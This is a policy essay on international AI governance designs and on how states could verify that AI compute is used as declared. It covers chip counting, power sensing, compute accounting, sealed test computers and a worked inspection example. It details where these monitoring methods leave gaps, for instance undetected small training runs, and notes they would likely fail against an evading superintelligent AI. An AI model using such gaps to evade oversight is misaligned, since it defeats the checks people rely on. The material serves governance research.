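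Hendrycks and colleagues reply that missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, and that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. A government that admits inspectors can show that a data centre only serves customers, so nobody has a reason to attack it. They suggest that AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, since a program could report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets. They also mention a joint off-switch, and they do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

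Adding inspections makes the plan more attractive but also turns it into a more ordinary agreement, backed by the threat of sabotage if it breaks down. Without inspections, a rival is unlikely to detect a secret bid reliably enough to deter it. The threat of sabotage could still make a cautious government hesitate, and states can already make it.

### A coalition that leads and then bargains

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that democracies should slow AI development without giving up their lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now considers current models a "gold mine" for such research, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

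His plan has three steps, though governments and companies need not take them strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access its own employees have. They check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They need the government's help with this, since competitors that agree to slow their products may break competition law.
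3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The evaluators also matter for the next two steps, because competitors have no other good way to know that a company is really going slowly.

The plan's main limit is the size of the American lead. As Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, summarises it, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppose American developers are L months ahead and slow to a fraction *s* of their old speed, while Chinese developers continue as before. The lead lasts

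t = L / (1 − s)

months, and in that time the slowdown has delayed American progress by (1 − s) × t, which is simply L. A six-month lead therefore buys six extra months, whether the Americans go at half speed for a year or at three-quarters speed for two years.

Scher and colleagues estimated the lead at about six months, which is not enough for the year or two that Amodei wants. He needs either a bigger lead or a Chinese slowdown, so export controls are very important to his plan. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers), according to The Indian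 Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In a separate paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argued that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against smuggling and distillation. That would match the time Amodei hopes to gain. But the swarm of AI agents he fears could appear within a year, so the longer lead might come after the danger he wants time to prepare for.

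### China's answer, and the trouble with a large lead

Beijing rejected the proposal within two days. Guo Jiakun of the Chinese Foreign Ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook full of measures to contain China. The Decoder, a technology news site, had also found Cold War logic in Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

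China's reaction is understandable, because the plan asks Beijing to cooperate on safety, and perhaps to let outsiders check its developers, while the United States deliberately keeps China behind. Amodei supports this approach because he thinks a Chinese lead would be worse. He thinks projects linked to the Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if those projects avoided the risks, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

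Bauschard also thinks the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a large American lead would be safe. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that gave the same warning. Hendrycks and colleagues would predict this too, since they expect superpowers not to accept a large disadvantage in AI. China's motive for sabotage therefore grows as the coalition's plan succeeds.

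Supporters can answer that a lead also gives the United States something to bargain with. Anthropic said that a long lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. This is plausible if China expects to gain from a deal, and the most valuable thing the United States could offer is probably access to chips. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wants Washington to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls", which leaves relatively little to trade. China might still slow down out of fear of losing control of its own systems, but then the lead would not be the reason.

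The size of the lead is also hard to measure. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing to a pause. Bauschard points out that one country may have the best model while the other has more robots in its factories or better cyber defences. A coalition that wanted to slow down by exactly the length of its lead would have to guess that length, and it would fall behind if it guessed too high.

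Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself, noting that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown could protect a leading company from competitors. Any company's proposal raises the same conflict of interest, and the best answer is law. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators, and impose speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people setting the pace. He still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains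 that Amodei asserts the hopeful view of alignment more than he argues for it.

Trump opposed the plan. The Korea Times reported that he called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. But the White House accord he signed later that month advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, according to Amodei. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Coordination between companies, and then with China, is much further off.

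### Standards first

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would begin with a testing body in one country and hope that others copy it. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), he models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American stockbrokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The industry would pay most of the costs so that the body could afford skilled staff and enough computing power for large tests. According to Axios, independent members would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of companies, government and open-source developers.

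A model would count as frontier-class if it scored above certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks, which the body would update regularly. The rules would therefore cover a dangerous model trained with little compute, which a compute threshold could miss. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. The rules would depend on well-chosen benchmarks, and a developer might try to make its model score just below the thresholds.

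At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test them for cyber and biological dangers, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the situation became serious enough.

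Hassabis's plan won support quickly because companies had just seen the Trump administration use an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Axios, which reported the freeze, said Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure. Peers reports in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft both praised the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) explains that Amodei preferred a government agency more like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with the power to block a model from its first day. In his June essay, he also proposed letting the state reverse a release, according to Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026).

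### How American standards might spread

Hassabis calls the American body a starting point for shared international standards but says little about how these would come about. The most obvious route is access to the US market. The tests could apply to frontier-class models from any country, so a Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have to submit its model. Other governments might then accept a pass on the American tests and avoid the cost of building their own laboratories.

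Aviation has worked roughly like this for decades, but it also shows how a country can lose the trust such a system depends on. Many regulators relied heavily on the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX, and the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing's staff. On 11 March 2019, after the second fatal crash, China grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA, which followed two days later. An AI body that depends on the industry's money and expertise could lose foreign trust in the same way, particularly if it approved an American model that later caused serious harm.

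Under the plan, the United States would have to pass a law or regulation before the tests could become compulsory. The Chinese government would not have to do anything, but a Chinese company would have to hand its best model to a body that works with American national laboratories. Beijing might well forbid this, as Washington probably would if the roles were reversed. A more acceptable arrangement would be for each country to run its own tests using a common method and recognise the other's results. Sharing best practices for testing with China, as Bessent wanted to do, could be a first step.

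Open models are harder to control through the market. The United States could stop its own companies from hosting a Chinese model that had failed the tests, but people elsewhere could still download it. Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that support for the plan was growing, alongside news of Kimi K3, a powerful new open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Hassabis hopes that developers will want the prestige of being a recognised frontier lab. That might attract a company that sells to foreign banks and hospitals, but it would not persuade one that Beijing had told to stay out of the plan.

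A test before release also comes too late for some of the dangers. The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, and a developer can use a model for its own research for months without ever releasing it. FINRA and its predecessor similarly missed Bernard Madoff's fraud despite examining his brokerage for years, partly because he ran the fraud through an advisory business outside their jurisdiction. Amodei's embedded evaluators would see more because they would be present during training. The United States could have both evaluators inside the companies and a common set of tests before release.

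### An international agency with inspectors

The other common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how widely they could deploy a system. The Call for Control later asked the UN to consider a similar body.

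At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, also called for an international body to bring national AI safety authorities together. Governments would begin with minimum measures, such as a register of models and agreed "tripwires", meaning signs of danger that require a response. Over time the body could set standards for verification, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance. Washington and Beijing would have to commit to much less at the start than they would under an agency with full inspection powers, because each would keep control over its own developers.

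The IAEA's work depends on a clear measure of danger. A state that has accepted full inspections declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none is missing. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, and plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much in time. If a state breaks the rules, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

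An AI agency could count chips and declared training runs, but nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, so the agency would have no equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors could confirm that a country was keeping to an agreed compute threshold, but they could not give the assurance most people would want, that everything below the threshold was harmless.

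The comparison with the IAEA also tends to hide a political difference. The IAEA's strictest routine inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and China, which already have them, accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. Those two countries also have the most important AI sites. An AI agency that followed the nuclear pattern would therefore mainly inspect countries such as Canada and Brazil. To inspect the leading developers, it would need powers that neither government has ever given the IAEA over its weapons programme.

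Enforcement would be difficult because China and the United States each have a veto in the Security Council. An agency could expose a violation by either country, but the council could not punish it.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, offers a partial answer by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adequate rules and enforced them, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Foreign inspectors would not need to enter every laboratory, and members could enforce the rules through trade without going to the Security Council.

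Aviation again offers a precedent. In January 2014 the FAA found that India's aviation regulator did not meet international safety standards. Indian airlines could not add flights to the United States until April 2015, after India had improved its oversight. The pressure worked because India wanted the flights and the remedy was reasonably cheap. Similar pressure would be weaker against China or the United States, whose AI products many countries would find hard to give up. Trager and colleagues also limit their plan to civilian AI, so it would not cover military laboratories.

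An agency could begin with weaker powers and acquire stronger ones after a scare. After inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme, IAEA members drew up a protocol, finished in 1997, that gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. This precedent is a reasonable reply to the objection that the great powers would never accept an AI inspectorate today. But the protocol took six years, and governments may not have that long after the first serious failure of AI governance.

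### A framework convention with protocols

A framework convention like the one on the ozone layer commits governments to meet regularly and share information, and leaves specific limits to later protocols. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, apply this approach to AI. Their convention would aim to share the benefits of AI, reduce risks on a global scale, and let humanity make legitimate decisions about its future with AI.

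Poorer countries could have good reason to join such a convention, because it would give them access to useful technology as well as restrict them. The United States and China would have to negotiate regularly but would not have to limit their developers immediately. Scher and colleagues also propose reaching binding limits in stages, but they specify the end point at the start. Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave it open, which makes it easier for a government that doubts the danger to take part.

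The ozone treaties are the best argument for this approach. The first cuts came quickly, and the Montreal Protocol has a procedure that would suit AI particularly well. If its members fail to reach consensus, they can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. An AI protocol with the same procedure could lower its compute threshold every year as training methods improved.

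The usual objection is that a framework can become a substitute for action. Governments signed the UN climate convention in 1992 but did not agree on binding cuts until the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The protocol came into force only in 2005, without the United States, and global emissions kept rising. The ozone negotiators' advantages included alarming measurements over Antarctica and the small number of large companies producing ozone-depleting chemicals, which were already working on substitutes. Frontier AI also has few large producers, but their governments do not agree on the evidence, and there is no safe substitute yet for a more capable AI system.

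A framework convention on AI already exists, but it does not limit how capable a system may become. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024 after about two years of negotiation. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. China did not take part. The convention commits parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it exempts national defence and lets governments leave out activities that protect national security.

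Defenders of the approach can reply that a convention lets negotiators act quickly when opinion changes. If an AI accident frightened governments in 2028, they would already have a secretariat, a schedule of meetings and perhaps a draft protocol. This preparation is of some use and takes little effort. The main risk is that leaders would sign, claim to have dealt with the problem, and lose interest until the accident happened.

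### The five designs compared

Governments can combine these designs. A testing body could supply the methods for a later protocol, and an agency could give rivals information that deterrence alone does not provide. A combination is most likely to cause trouble when a coalition pursues a large lead while its rival believes in using sabotage to prevent one. The starting dates in the table are rough estimates that assume the main governments are willing.

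| Design | What it limits | Who must join | What someone must verify | How soon it could start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence by sabotage | Bids for dominance through superintelligence; ordinary AI services continue | Nobody has to sign, but the United States and China must take each other's threats seriously | Whether a rival's project is a bid for dominance | Immediately in a crude form; agreed rules on responses would take longer |
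| A coalition that leads, then bargains | The pace of frontier development in democracies, and China's access to chips | American developers and the allies that make chip equipment; China for the last step | Whether companies keep to the pace, where chips go and how long the lead is | Embedded evaluators began at Anthropic in 2026; limits across the industry need government support |
| Standards first | The release of models that fail safety tests | American frontier developers, then foreign ones that want American customers | Dangerous capabilities before release | Within months as a voluntary scheme; later as a legal requirement |
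| International agency with inspectors | Training or deployment above agreed thresholds | The United States and China, and eventually every country with large AI sites | That declared sites follow the rules and that no large site is hidden | One or two years for common standards; several more for inspections |
| Framework convention with protocols | Nothing specific at first; each protocol adds its own limits | As many countries as possible; the United States and China for any limit on frontier models | National reports at first, then whatever each protocol requires | About two years for the convention; the date of the first binding limit is open |

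## How could states check that others comply?

Every design in the last section needs someone to check whether a government is telling the truth about its AI work. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, thinks nobody could do this with China because "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (quoted in Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, are more hopeful, and argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries cooperate.

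Sacks is wrong about the simplest checks, since inspectors could begin counting chips within months of an agreement. He may be right, for now, about the most important ones, because nobody can yet confirm what thousands of chips have been computing if a determined state is trying to hide it.

Two long surveys, both public by mid-2025, cover most of the possible methods. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed the literature, consulted experts and rated more than a hundred measures for feasibility. (Aaron Scher later co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty.) A "high" rating means that they know of no major technical obstacle, "medium" that fewer than 200 experts could probably invent what is missing in a year, and "low" that the measure is politically hopeless or technically very hard. They also estimate how long each measure would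 take to design and introduce if governments were as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) adapted a framework that nuclear inspectors use. They collected methods from the literature and judged each for effectiveness, false alarms, secrecy, security, speed and cost. They then interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations, asking them to point out mistakes and gaps or to answer narrower technical questions. The interviews were a check on the findings and do not show that the specialists endorse them. The paper has not been through formal peer review.

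### Four questions about a declaration

Verification starts with a declaration. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, anyone with thousands of AI chips reports where the chips are and what they did, including the models, data and code involved. Inspectors then have four questions to answer:

1. Did the chips really do the declared work?
2. Did that work obey the rules?
3. Did the same chips also do something that the owner left out?
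4. Does the owner have other chips that it never declared?

The owner has complied if the answers are yes, yes, no and no. Inspectors notice a false declaration when two records that should agree do not, such as a factory's sales and the register of chips, or a site's electricity use and its log of work.

The system is roughly as effective as its weakest part. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of the violations covered by each of the first three questions, but only 30 per cent of those covered by the fourth. A government that wanted to cheat would do it in the area the fourth question covers, so its chance of being caught would be about 30 per cent, and money spent on improving detection in the other three areas would be wasted.

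States would need to answer only the fourth question to check compliance with a cap on the number of chips a country may own, but all of the questions to check compliance with a halt on training, like the one in the MIRI draft.

The inspectors could come from an international body or from the other government. An international body is easier to trust with secrets, but it has no spies of its own and takes longer to set up. As a compromise, a national office could hire citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. The inspectors would not have to punish violations, since enforcement is a separate job, although some technical checks could both verify and enforce compliance. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies verification and enforcement mechanisms together.

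### Counting and locating chips

The most direct check is for inspectors to visit a declared data centre and compare the chips with a register of serial numbers. They do not have to look at every chip. If a fraction *f* of the declared chips is missing and inspectors pick *n* at random, the chance that they find at least one gap is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, 59 checks give a 95 per cent chance of noticing. It takes about 300 checks to have the same chance if only 1 per cent are missing. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits can show whether anyone moves chips in or out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as already deployable, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously.

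Counting declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones, so inspectors would have to track each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. This is realistic for new chips, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart. Older chips are harder to track because millions are already in use and no central register has tracked them. One estimate put Nvidia's 2024 shipments of H100s at 1.5 to 2 million. An inventory that missed 1 per cent of 2 million would leave 20,000 unaccounted for, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about five months.

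States could also check the location of chips remotely. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow the area down. Owners might prefer this to having inspectors in the building, because it reveals only a rough position. But it works only if nobody can extract the key, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a capable state. They rate the method's feasibility as high but expect it to take two to four years.

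### Satellite images and power

Satellites can photograph a large data centre's construction, cooling equipment and power lines without anyone's permission, but the images don't show what is inside. Probably only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres hold AI chips, and from above a data centre can look like other industrial buildings. Both surveys therefore treat images as a way to choose which sites to visit, and Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings.

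States can learn a little more from a site's electricity use. Each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so a site that draws 10 megawatts can run at most about 7,000 of them at full speed. A site that draws no power cannot be training anything, so a complete shutdown is the easiest promise to check. But a shutdown also stops permitted work, which makes it one of the most burdensome promises to keep.

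### Confirming what the chips did

Training a model and answering customers' questions use the same basic arithmetic, so inspectors cannot tell them apart from individual operations. They need either the owner's records or measurements of how the chips behave as a group.

One method is to repeat part of the declared work. The owner keeps a log with the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model. Inspectors rerun randomly chosen segments on computers that both sides trust and compare the results with the log. If they match, the declared work almost certainly took place. The formula for counting chips also applies here, so a few hundred segments can be enough to check an enormous log.

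Even an honest owner may find it hard to reproduce a model's results exactly. Computers round off long sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Baker and colleagues list six such obstacles and think each has a fairly simple remedy, such as recording the random numbers used or doing the arithmetic in whole numbers. They also warn that inspectors would need further tests to make sure the records are genuine.

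Repeating the work answers the first question but not the third, since a perfect log can still be incomplete. Inspectors can look for missing work with a kind of bookkeeping called compute accounting:

unexplained compute = chips × time × speed − confirmed compute.

The result is only as accurate as the estimate of speed. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP on paper may take 1.5 × 10²⁵ in practice. An inspector who didn't allow for this would find a large gap even where the operator had reported honestly.

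Sensors can improve the estimate by measuring each chip's power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Scher and Thiergart suggest first letting an inspector read the code while the site does permitted work, and recording how much power the chips draw. The inspector would then monitor only the power, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take less than two years, although it is unclear how stable the patterns would be. Baker and colleagues consider sensors too imprecise to detect small amounts of undeclared work.

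Inspectors can learn more from the data that chips send one another. A tap on those connections would record random samples to compare with the declared work. Capturing all the data would require manufacturers to redesign hardware that sits beside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking the link between the data centre and the outside world instead. This method requires equipment at one point rather than thousands, and is meant to answer the first and third questions.

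A cruder approach is to limit the connections between chips. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange corrections to billions of parameters, while chips running a trained model to answer questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could therefore have the site divided into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups, without needing to see any code. Scher and Thiergart rate this approach highly and think it could be ready in under a year, but new methods of training over slow connections may make it less useful. It would also hamper some permitted work, such as generating video.

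The chips could give the most detailed evidence. A feature called secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of every job. Makers already include versions of this feature, but individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security of several leading companies' hardware. A flaw built into a chip is often permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. It would be quicker to put a separate secure processor beside each chip, inside a case that reveals or resists tampering. Designers call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, and Scher and Thiergart expect it to take two to five years.

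The second question, whether the work obeyed the rules, may require testing a model for dangerous abilities. Inspectors can confirm that they are testing the right model by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file. They can be much less sure that the test will bring out all of the model's dangerous abilities, even if the developer is honest.

### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

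Large AI projects involve many people, and it is hard to make all of them keep a secret. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper lists 1,254. Neither figure is likely to include everyone who builds and maintains the data centres.

A treaty could give these people safe ways to report a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest regular in-person meetings between staff and inspectors, so that an employer cannot tell who has reported something. Staff could also review the parts of their employer's declaration that concern their own work, since an engineer may immediately spot a false statement that an inspector would need weeks to find. Governments could pay rewards only when other evidence confirms a report, and offer asylum to people in danger.

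Inspectors can interview staff to look for inconsistent accounts and to ask about things that sensors don't measure, such as whether a company follows its own safety rules. But silence from staff proves little, because only a small, carefully chosen group may know about a violation, and employees in an authoritarian state may be too frightened to speak. There will also be fewer people to interview as AI takes over more of the engineering.

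Intelligence agencies can check compliance without the other side's consent, using informants, intercepted messages and hacking. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from such agencies. But their evidence is hard to use in public. A government that reveals how it found a hidden site may lose the source, but if it offers no proof, other countries may not believe the accusation.

### What exists now and what needs research

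The table shows Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 rating of each method and where the method fits in Baker and colleagues' scheme. That scheme has six "layers", each a set of checks that could in principle be enough on its own to answer all four questions.

| Method | Feasibility and time needed | Place in the six-layer scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips, with inspectors to count them | High, under 1 year | Tracking chips from factory to disposal supports the sensor and tap layers |
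| Satellite images | High, under 1 year | A supplement, unable to settle any question alone |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High, under 1 year | Not a separate layer |
| Power patterns, after an inspector has read the code | High, under 2 years | Sensors are a layer, with unsolved technical problems |
| Repeating part of the work | Medium, 1–5 years | Supports the sensor layer; needs computers both sides trust |
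| Secure processor beside each chip | Medium, 2–5 years | Closely related to the layer of taps on connections |
| Signing and similar security functions in the chip | Medium, 1–3 years | A layer, with severe security problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | High, under 1 year | A layer, nearly ready, effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | High, under 1 year | A layer, simple, effectiveness unclear |
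| National intelligence | No single rating | A layer, in use already, effectiveness unclear |

According to both surveys, governments could start by relying on people and inspections, most of the technical methods need years of work, and today's chips can't be trusted to be secure against a major state. Scher and Thiergart write that the methods they describe would probably fail against a superintelligent AI that was trying to evade them.

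They differ most on what to do before the verification technology is ready. Scher and Thiergart think giving inspectors access can often replace it. If inspectors may enter the building, install cameras and read the code, many agreements are probably verifiable even if governments need them very soon. Baker and colleagues put more weight on having several independent layers, so that the rest still work if one fails. They give no dates for the technical layers, but they identify the problems researchers must solve first.

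The surveys also differ in scope. Baker and colleagues cover only work that takes thousands of chips for several months. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with a few hundred chips may need monitoring too, because developers are increasingly able to train one model across distant sites. If they are right, verification would require many more inspections and be much more intrusive.

A high rating means that governments could set up a measure, not that the measure would catch anyone. This distinction explains most of the apparent disagreement about whistleblowers, although Scher and Thiergart are also more confident that whistleblowers would help.

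The times in the table also assume a crash programme. A method rated at five years in November 2024 would be ready in late 2029 only if governments had begun such a programme in 2024, and none is publicly known to have done so. Baker and colleagues found specific grants for this kind of hardware totalling $4.1 million in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected after an announcement in 2025. The slower methods are therefore probably still about as many years away as they were when Scher and Thiergart rated them.

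### How much can inspectors see?

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and each inspection was also a chance to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* uses the episode to show that no expert can calculate the right number of inspections, because the number depends on how much doubt a government will accept.

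AI makes compliance harder to check because the evidence that would show whether a state is complying is often information it wants to keep secret. A rival with a copy of a model's parameters can use the model, and the training code may be even more valuable. A log of customers' questions can contain medical records or military plans. Even a list of data centres could help an enemy choose targets, though the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

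The most promising approach is to check secret code and data on computers that output little more than "pass" or "fail". Inspectors would supply and guard a small set of these computers so that the owner of the secrets could not tamper with them. The owner would control the room around them, including the cables and anyone walking out. Both surveys rely on such computers to repeat samples of work, but Baker and colleagues still list building them as an open task.

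Chips can do something similar by themselves through a feature called Confidential Computing, which keeps data encrypted and lets only an approved program use it. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, running safety tests without exposing either side's material. Verifying a treaty would be much harder, because nobody in the pilot was trying to cheat.

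Other answers limit what inspectors collect. Inspectors can measure power without reading code, or delete customers' data after a few days. Governments can keep AI chips away from military bases, so that inspectors can visit the chips without entering a base. Scher and Thiergart also suggest inspectors who live on site and have little contact with home. Operators could also erase the memory of the AI inspectors that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest after each inspection, but both governments would first have to trust these inspectors.

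War on the Rocks argues that these problems make one another worse. Hiding more information leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand stricter checks. Better software for analysing measurements also finds more secrets in them. The second point is convincing for raw data that leaves the site, but weaker for a sealed computer that releases only a one-word result. But if that result is "fail", the accused government will deny it, and other countries will want to see the evidence, which the computer was built to keep secret.

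The checks could also give governments new powers over their own people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which covers the even harder task of checking limits on research, warns that others could use its methods to cause harm. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of a remote off-switch, and they advise against developing better lie detectors.

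### One data centre that says it trains nothing

Suppose a data centre's operator declares 12,800 H100 chips. The operator says that for 30 days it used them only to answer customers' questions, with one existing model of 70 billion parameters, and that it processed 80 trillion tokens of text. As in the MIRI draft, the agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP.

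Inspectors check 300 serial numbers at random and find every chip, so they can be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of the site's chips are missing. The site draws 18 megawatts, which is what 12,800 busy chips should use, so few extra ones could be running.

Next they compare the model's digital fingerprint with the one in the register. The two match, so the file is an existing model, unaltered. They then rerun 300 randomly chosen batches of questions on the trusted computers. The answers match as well, which makes it unlikely that more than about 1 per cent of the log is false.

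Then they compare how much computation the chips could have done with how much was needed to answer questions. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, the chips could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the month. Answering questions takes roughly 2 × parameters × tokens, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That leaves about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP unexplained, twice the limit for a new model. Low demand at night and repairs could easily explain a gap of 16 per cent, but the numbers alone are not enough to confirm this.

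Limiting the connections between groups of chips removes much of this doubt. Suppose the site has 100 groups of 128 chips, and each group can send out 10 megabytes a second, several times what it needs to send its text. To train a model of this size together in the usual way, the groups would have to exchange about 140 gigabytes at every step, which would take almost four hours. Ten thousand steps would take more than four years. One group working alone would need over seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so monthly checks would take place before it got there.

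However, one group could reach the lower limit, which applies to further training of an existing model, in about 23 days. Neither the slow connections nor the accounting can rule that out, so inspectors would have to rely on sensors and staff. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports a November 2026 trial of almost exactly this case, using measurements of the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The recordings cover training, answering questions and work unrelated to AI, and they include some training during periods declared as answering questions. This is the right thing to test, but the measurements come from one specially equipped chip. Inspectors would need the method to work on thousands of chips at once, as customers' demand changes all day, with few enough false alarms to investigate each one.

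Interviews might settle the matter if the staff who assign work to the chips gave consistent accounts. Even then, the inspectors would know only about this site. The owner might have chips elsewhere, and finding out would depend on the national register and intelligence. The inspectors also wouldn't know whether the permitted work was harmless.

If the sensors detected something odd, inspectors would have options between ignoring it and accusing a government. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps, from a request for an explanation to a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary pause or a partial penalty. A pause would stop any training under way, but it would also cut off the site's customers and would not reveal what the chips had been used for the month before.

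## Why do the major powers find agreement hard?

The American and Chinese governments both say that people should stay in control of AI, and each would probably feel safer if the other slowed down. But neither can be sure the other would keep a promise to slow down, and a state that kept its promise alone could lose a great deal. A simple model shows when this problem is enough to prevent an agreement.

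### A model with two states

Suppose two states must each choose between restraining their AI development and racing. The payoffs below are invented, and the payoff for racing while the other state restrains can be 3 or 5.

| Your choice | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 or 5 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the other state restrains. Restraint is then worth 4p on average. If a state gets 3 from racing alone, racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, so restraint is better when p is above 50 per cent. Both states want mutual restraint and only need enough confidence in each other to choose it.

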